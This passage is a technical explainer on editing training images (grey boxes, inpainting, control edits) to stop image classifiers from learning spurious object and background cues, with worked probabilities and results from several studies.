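SPIRE keeps the originals and adds 160 copies. In 40 of them it has covered the person, in 40 the racket, and in the remaining 80 it has pasted in one or the other. Among the copies with a covered object,

P(racket | object removed) = 40/(40 + 40) = 0.5,

which is also the share of rackets in the whole set. The pasted copies are balanced in the same way.

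Random removal makes one copy of every image that has something to remove. The 90 images with both objects give 45 copies with only a racket and 45 with only a person. The 20 images with a single object lose it and join the "neither" group. So

P(racket | object removed) = 45/(45 + 45 + 20) ≈ 0.41,

compared with 0.47 over all 310 images. The trace is therefore a weak sign that there is no racket. A bigger problem is that people still predict rackets, which appear in 62% of the images with a person and 33% of those without.

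### Where the balance breaks down

Objects can also be linked negatively. In COCO, ties are rarer in photographs with cats, and the classifier learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. Suppose that 90 images show only a tie, 90 only a cat, 10 both and 10 neither. SPIRE again brings every group to 90, but it fills the "neither" group by removing objects and the "both" group by pasting them. Every image with a removed object now lacks a tie, and every image with a pasted object has one:

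P(tie | object removed) = 0 and P(tie | object added) = 1.

Random removal is hardly better here, at 5/190, or about 0.03. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRE creates potential new shortcuts in this case. Even so, when the negative link was strong, SPIRE was more accurate on unedited photographs than any of the five earlier methods they tested.

The balance can fail for rackets too if a network combines cues. In each of SPIRE's 160 copies, exactly one of the two objects is visible, so an edited image with a person never shows a racket. A network could treat a person as a sign of a racket in ordinary images and as a sign of no racket in edited ones. It would then classify 180 of the 200 originals and all 160 copies correctly, or 94% of the images. Qraitem and colleagues proved that no set of added images can remove this problem.

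SPIRE worked best when the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, and this may be part of the reason. A final layer adds up evidence from fixed features, so it can't easily reverse the meaning of "person" whenever a grey box is present. The earlier layers don't change, so they can't become better at detecting edits. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Rare objects cause another difficulty. Only about 3% of COCO images contain a racket, so for such classes SPIRE adds an equal number δ of person-free and racket-free copies, choosing δ to make rackets equally common with and without people:

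both/(both + person only + δ) = (racket only + δ)/(racket only + neither + δ).

For 10,000 images with COCO's proportions, δ is roughly 250. Rackets then appear in about 5% of all images but in half of those with a grey box, so the box is evidence for a racket. Plumb and colleagues considered matching the overall share instead, but chose 0.5 because it gives the highest loss to a model that relies on the box, and because they would not be measuring accuracy on images with boxes.

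### Grey boxes against inpainting

While choosing SPIRE's settings, the researchers compared two ways of removing objects. They used one pair, bottles and people, with a link of 95%, and measured accuracy on unedited photographs drawn equally from the four groups. The table gives the mean of eight trials, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Removal | Final layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
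|---|---|---|
| Grey box | 70.4% (1.7) | 69.4% (1.3) |
| Inpainting | 70.2% (1.3) | 68.2% (1.4) |

With the final layer retrained, the difference of 0.2 points is well within the noise. However, the two methods also differed in mask shape, because the grey fill covered the object's bounding box while the inpainting followed its outline. Mask leakage could therefore have offset any benefit from a more realistic fill. The inpainter was EdgeConnect, a GAN from 2019.

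The researchers used grey boxes for their larger experiment on all of COCO. They found 29 pairs where covering one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Covering an object changed predictions only 10% of the time on average, so a general reaction to grey boxes is unlikely to explain these pairs. SPIRE raised average precision from 46.2% to 47.3% on a test mix in which the companion objects didn't predict the label, and lowered it from 64.1% to 63.7% on the usual mix. On UnRel, the collection of unusual combinations, average precision rose from 38.9% to 41.3%.

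These gains are small, but the gain was much larger on a task where the classifier had to distinguish photographs whose captions mentioned a runway from those whose captions mentioned a street. The classifier relied heavily on airplanes. Covering an airplane can't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE couldn't balance the boxes between the two classes. For every image with an airplane, it made a copy with a grey box over the airplane, and for every image without one, it made a copy with an airplane pasted in. The boxes were therefore as strongly linked to runways as the airplanes had been.

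Average precision on the balanced test mix still rose from 48.9% to 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over sixteen trials. The test photographs were unedited, so recognising grey boxes couldn't have raised the score.

### Is fidelity what matters?

These results suggest that object removal can work even when the edited images don't look real. A grey box is very unrealistic, yet it matched inpainting in one experiment and improved a classifier by 34 points in another.

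The choice of fill made a large difference in Chang and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment but not in Roder and Schweighofer's, where the fill no longer predicted the label. A realistic fill therefore seems to matter most when traces of the fill predict the label.

Plumb and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which objects to remove, using grey boxes for all of them. SPIRE gave the best accuracy on the balanced test mix, ahead of random removal and of removing only the main object. Since the fill was the same, the difference came from which images received it. But SPIRE also balanced how often rackets appeared with and without people, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of doing that from the benefit of balancing the boxes.

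The runway result complicates the argument for balance, because those boxes were both obvious and predictive. A predictive trace seems to make failure more likely but not certain. In the same study, accuracy also hardly fell for 5 of 13 pairs of COCO objects, even when the companion object predicted the label almost perfectly, so the networks had relied little on that cue.

### Control edits as training data

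Researchers can also balance a trace by adding control edits to the training set. For each copy with an erased duck, they could move the duck's mask to an empty part of the original photograph, inpaint there, and keep the label "duck". Reusing the mask also balances the shape and size of the hole, but not its position.

Adding control edits solves only part of the problem. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of ducks on lakes and no lakes without ducks:

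| Training images | Edited lakes labelled "duck" | Unedited lakes labelled "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and copies without the duck | 0% | 100% |
| The same, plus control edits | 50% | 100% |
| Copies without the duck and control edits only | 50% | No such images |

In the middle row, a lake still perfectly predicts a duck in images with no trace. A network that recognises unedited images can keep using the lake in them, and in ordinary use it will receive only unedited images. Replacing the originals with control edits prevents this.

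The evidence for using control edits in training is mostly indirect. For example, Dwibedi and colleagues improved their results by pasting in extra objects for the model to ignore. No study seems to have directly compared the same removal augmentation with and without control edits.

### Editing every image alike

Better evidence supports editing all the training images, which leaves no unedited group for the network to treat differently. In Hirota and colleagues' control-edit test, predictions hardly changed when the model had been trained only on inpainted images.

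Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, recommends the same precaution and gives a reason that applies even to perfect edits. In the study's simplified model, a classifier weighs each cue by

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is how often the cue agrees with the label. A background that agrees 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9. If the researcher gives every training image a random background, ρ becomes 0.5 and the weight is zero. If only half the images get one, ρ is 0.725 and the weight is still about 1.0. A network that can recognise the edited half could do worse than this, because it could keep the full weight for the unedited images.

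A network trained only on edited images may do worse on ordinary ones, as happened with ImageNet composites. Finishing training on unedited photographs, as Qraitem and colleagues do, can help but may bring back some of the original bias.

A milder version would pass the unedited photographs through the inpainter's autoencoder without filling anything, so that all the images carry similar traces of it across the whole picture. The edited images would still differ in the fill and the seam.

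Researchers can also avoid marks in the pixels by editing the network's features. Plumb and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect people from those features, then shifted each image's features until the classifier's prediction changed. This in effect removed the person from images that had one and added a person to those that didn't. Average precision on the balanced mix was 79.9% without correction, 80.5% with grey boxes and 81.0% with edited features. The differences are within the noise, but editing the features required no outlines of the people. It changes only the most obvious sign of a person, so other signs may remain in the features.

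### Varying the fill and the mask

Using several fills at random stops a network from relying on the marks of one inpainter, but it doesn't fix an imbalance between labels. If grey boxes, noise and inpainting all appear only under "no duck", each still perfectly predicts that label, and the network only has to learn three cues instead of one. Random fills make more sense when every label gets the same mixture. The closest evidence comes from images with groceries pasted into them, where a mixture of blending methods worked better than any single one.

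Wider masks and rectangles help against leftover rims and revealing outlines, but neither changes how often edits occur under each label.

### Filtering out failed edits

An edit can also fail and leave the image wrongly labelled, for example when the duck remains in an image labelled "no duck". Alavi measured how much harm wrongly labelled edits can do, using a version of Waterbirds in which both the background and a watermark predicted the bird. The edits randomised the background but left the watermark unchanged. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination was 93.4% with correct edits, but fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label.

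In those faulty images, the watermark was the only one of the three features that still tended to match the label. A network can fit these images only by relying more on the watermark or by memorising them. The drop was much smaller when the edits also randomised the watermark. A swapped bird is a worse error than a leftover feather, so these numbers don't apply directly to object removal, but they show that a small share of bad edits can matter.

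Automatic filters vary a lot in quality. *Progressive Photorealistic Simplification* (2026) describes a classifier trained on about 8,000 pairs of original and edited crops to reject incomplete removals, invented objects and visible seams. It reached about 96% accuracy on validation data. On the *EditInspector* (2025) benchmark, a purpose-built method detected significant artefacts in text-guided edits with a balanced accuracy of only 64%, and GPT-4o reached 65.7%. That benchmark covers a wider range of edits, and newer models may do better.

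If 20% of removals fail, a filter that is right 96% of the time on both good and bad edits would leave about 1% failures among the images it accepts, compared with about 12% for a filter that is right 65% of the time on both.

Filters can also accept edits that fail to change the background. In Alavi's experiments, a vision-language model checked each generated edit. The edits it accepted damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of them changed the type of background. Worst-combination accuracy on Waterbirds was 80.0% with these edits, compared with 94.0% with exact edits and 74.1% with standard training.

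A person can check a sample of the accepted edits. If none of 50 is faulty, the true failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

with 95% confidence. A check of this size was enough for Alavi to catch an editing operation that swapped the bird every time. It would not rule out the 5% failure rate that did so much damage, and getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 clean examples. The checker should also compare rejection rates across classes, because a filter that rejects more edits in one class than another can unbalance a balanced set.

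### Looking for animals in the filled background

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, describe an unusually thorough screen for leftover objects. They wanted pairs of pictures showing the same dog on different backgrounds. The dog pictures came from Spawrious, which has no separate background layers, so they had to remove a dog from another picture to get each new background. Their procedure has five steps:

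1. A detector called DINO-X finds the dog, and the segmentation model SAM 2.1 traces it. The two masks must overlap by at least 0.80, where 1 means identical.
2. The mask grows by five pixels.
3. BrushNet, a diffusion inpainter, fills the hole three times with different random seeds. The prompt asks for an empty natural background without animals.
4. DINO-X searches each filled picture for "dog" and "animal". The program keeps the picture with the lowest detection score and rejects it if that score is 0.20 or more.
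5. People inspect 100 random pairs for each dataset and editing method. If more than 5% are faulty, the researchers change the settings and repeat the inspection.

This check searches the filled picture itself, unlike Fatima and colleagues' check. But the same detector finds the dog and checks the result, so both steps can miss an animal it doesn't recognise.

The whole process rejected 7.2% of the automatically made pairs. This figure combines rejections for damaged dogs, leftover cues, visible artefacts and disagreement between the masks, so it doesn't measure how often an animal remained. It also doesn't measure how many animals the screen missed.

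Wang and Lu used the accepted pairs to study how a background's influence spreads through a network. They ran the network on both pictures in a pair and replaced the old background's features with the new one's, one layer at a time. This reversed most of the old background's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the effect had spread to features outside the background region. This change occurred in 86% to 89% of the pairs of dog pictures, typically 60% to 64% of the way through the network.

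According to the study's subtitle, classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal, which here means removal inside the network, not full erasure from the picture. Blanking out an object's location in a late layer is therefore a poor substitute for erasing the object. Layer masking avoids this problem because it hides the region from the start.

### Can a network tell edited images from real ones?

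Testing can begin before the classifier is trained. Counting edited and unedited images under each label, and within each type of scene, takes very little effort and reveals most imbalances.

The next step is to train a probe, a separate network that classifies the training images as edited or real. The images should be resized and compressed exactly as they will be for the classifier. Each photograph and its edited copies must go together in either the probe's training set or its test set, or the probe could recognise the scene instead of the edit.

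A ready-made detector is a poor substitute for a trained probe. The detector in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* did no better than chance on edits from RePaint, the inpainter that works directly on pixels. This may simply be because the detector responds to traces left by an autoencoder, which RePaint does not use.

If the probe does well, a network could use the trace, but the classifier may still ignore it. The classifier may also rely on a trace that the probe misses. Wang and Lu erased information about a background or companion object from a classifier's features until a linear probe could barely detect it, with accuracy falling from 92.4% to 50.9%. Yet 28% of the original gap between the classifier's prediction and the cue-free prediction remained. The cue was part of the scene, not an editing trace, but the same limitation applies to any simple probe.

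### Does the trained classifier react to the edit?

Control edits on test images answer this more directly. A tester inpaints an empty patch, using masks of the same sizes and shapes as in training, and records how the score for the correct label changes. A second classifier, trained only on unedited images, gets the same test. The quantity of interest is

D = (s₁ − s₁′) − (s₂ − s₂′),

where s₁ and s₁′ are the average scores of the classifier trained with edits, before and after the control edit, and s₂ and s₂′ are those of the other classifier. Subtracting the second bracket removes the general reaction that any network may have to an edit. For the skin cancer classifiers described earlier, using sensitivity as the score gives D = 7.5 − 3.2 = 4.3 percentage points.

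D should be calculated separately for each label because a trace can raise one label's score and lower another's. A value near zero for every label is evidence that the classifier hasn't learned to use the trace, at least in the scenes tested.

The control has to be the same kind of operation as the edit being tested. Alavi first compared suspected cues with simple changes such as flips, crops and colour shifts. This test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits as cues, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison, none of the 30 passed, and the test still confirmed all the cues from its first round. Alavi made this change after seeing the failures, so the improvement needs a fresh test. Wang and Lu used a similar control and found that swapping in a background of the same type didn't reproduce their turning point.

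Measuring changes in the score also works better than counting changed labels. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had eight shortcuts. Randomising one rarely changed the predicted label because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed labels found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight.

Different controls can show which mark the classifier uses. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder without inpainting tests whether the classifier responds to the mark the autoencoder leaves across the whole picture. Inpainting an empty patch and restoring the original pixels around it tests whether the classifier responds to the fill or the seam.

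### Why must the test use different edits?

A classifier can do well on the kind of edit it trained on without having learned anything useful. Suppose a researcher trains a racket classifier on copies with the racket inpainted away, then tests it by inpainting the rackets out of 1,000 new photographs. A classifier that has learned "inpainting means no racket" would get all 1,000 right, but it could still report a racket in every unedited photograph of a person on a tennis court, including those with no racket.

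For this reason, Plumb and colleagues left out tests on the kind of edit a method had used in training. They tested SPIRE, which uses grey boxes in training, on inpainted images. It did better than the standard classifier in all these tests except one, where it did worse over part of the range. Familiarity with grey boxes can't easily explain the improvement.

A tester can apply the same idea by switching inpainters. The two inpainters should leave different marks, so they should not be built on the same autoencoder. *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) compares four removal tools and rates LaMa best for speed and for handling different resolutions, and ObjectClear best for removing shadows and reflections. LaMa and OmniPaint would make a useful pair because OmniPaint is based on FLUX, which has an autoencoder, and LaMa has none. If a classifier's advantage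 disappears when the inpainter changes, the classifier probably relied on the original inpainter's marks. The new tool may also leave more of the object behind, so the tester should check its output before drawing that conclusion.

### Scoring on unedited photographs

The main result should come from unedited photographs. Plumb and colleagues measured accuracy separately on unedited images from each of the four groups, then weighted the groups to match the balanced mix. When a group was too small, they searched online for more photographs until it had at least 30. Thirty images are enough to detect a large difference, but when accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

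Some groups are too rare even for that. In the skin cancer data that Plumb and colleagues used, hardly any malignant images had coloured stickers, so they created some by editing. On the resulting balanced mix, average precision with SPIRE rose from 71.0% to 76.4%, though they warn that the edited images may have influenced this result. On the ordinary mix, which needed no edited images, it went from 78.3% to 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

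Researchers should also report accuracy for every group, because the gap between groups can be misleading on its own. If a classifier finds 87% of rackets in images with people and 41% in images without people, the gap could close completely just because the classifier misses more rackets in the images with people.
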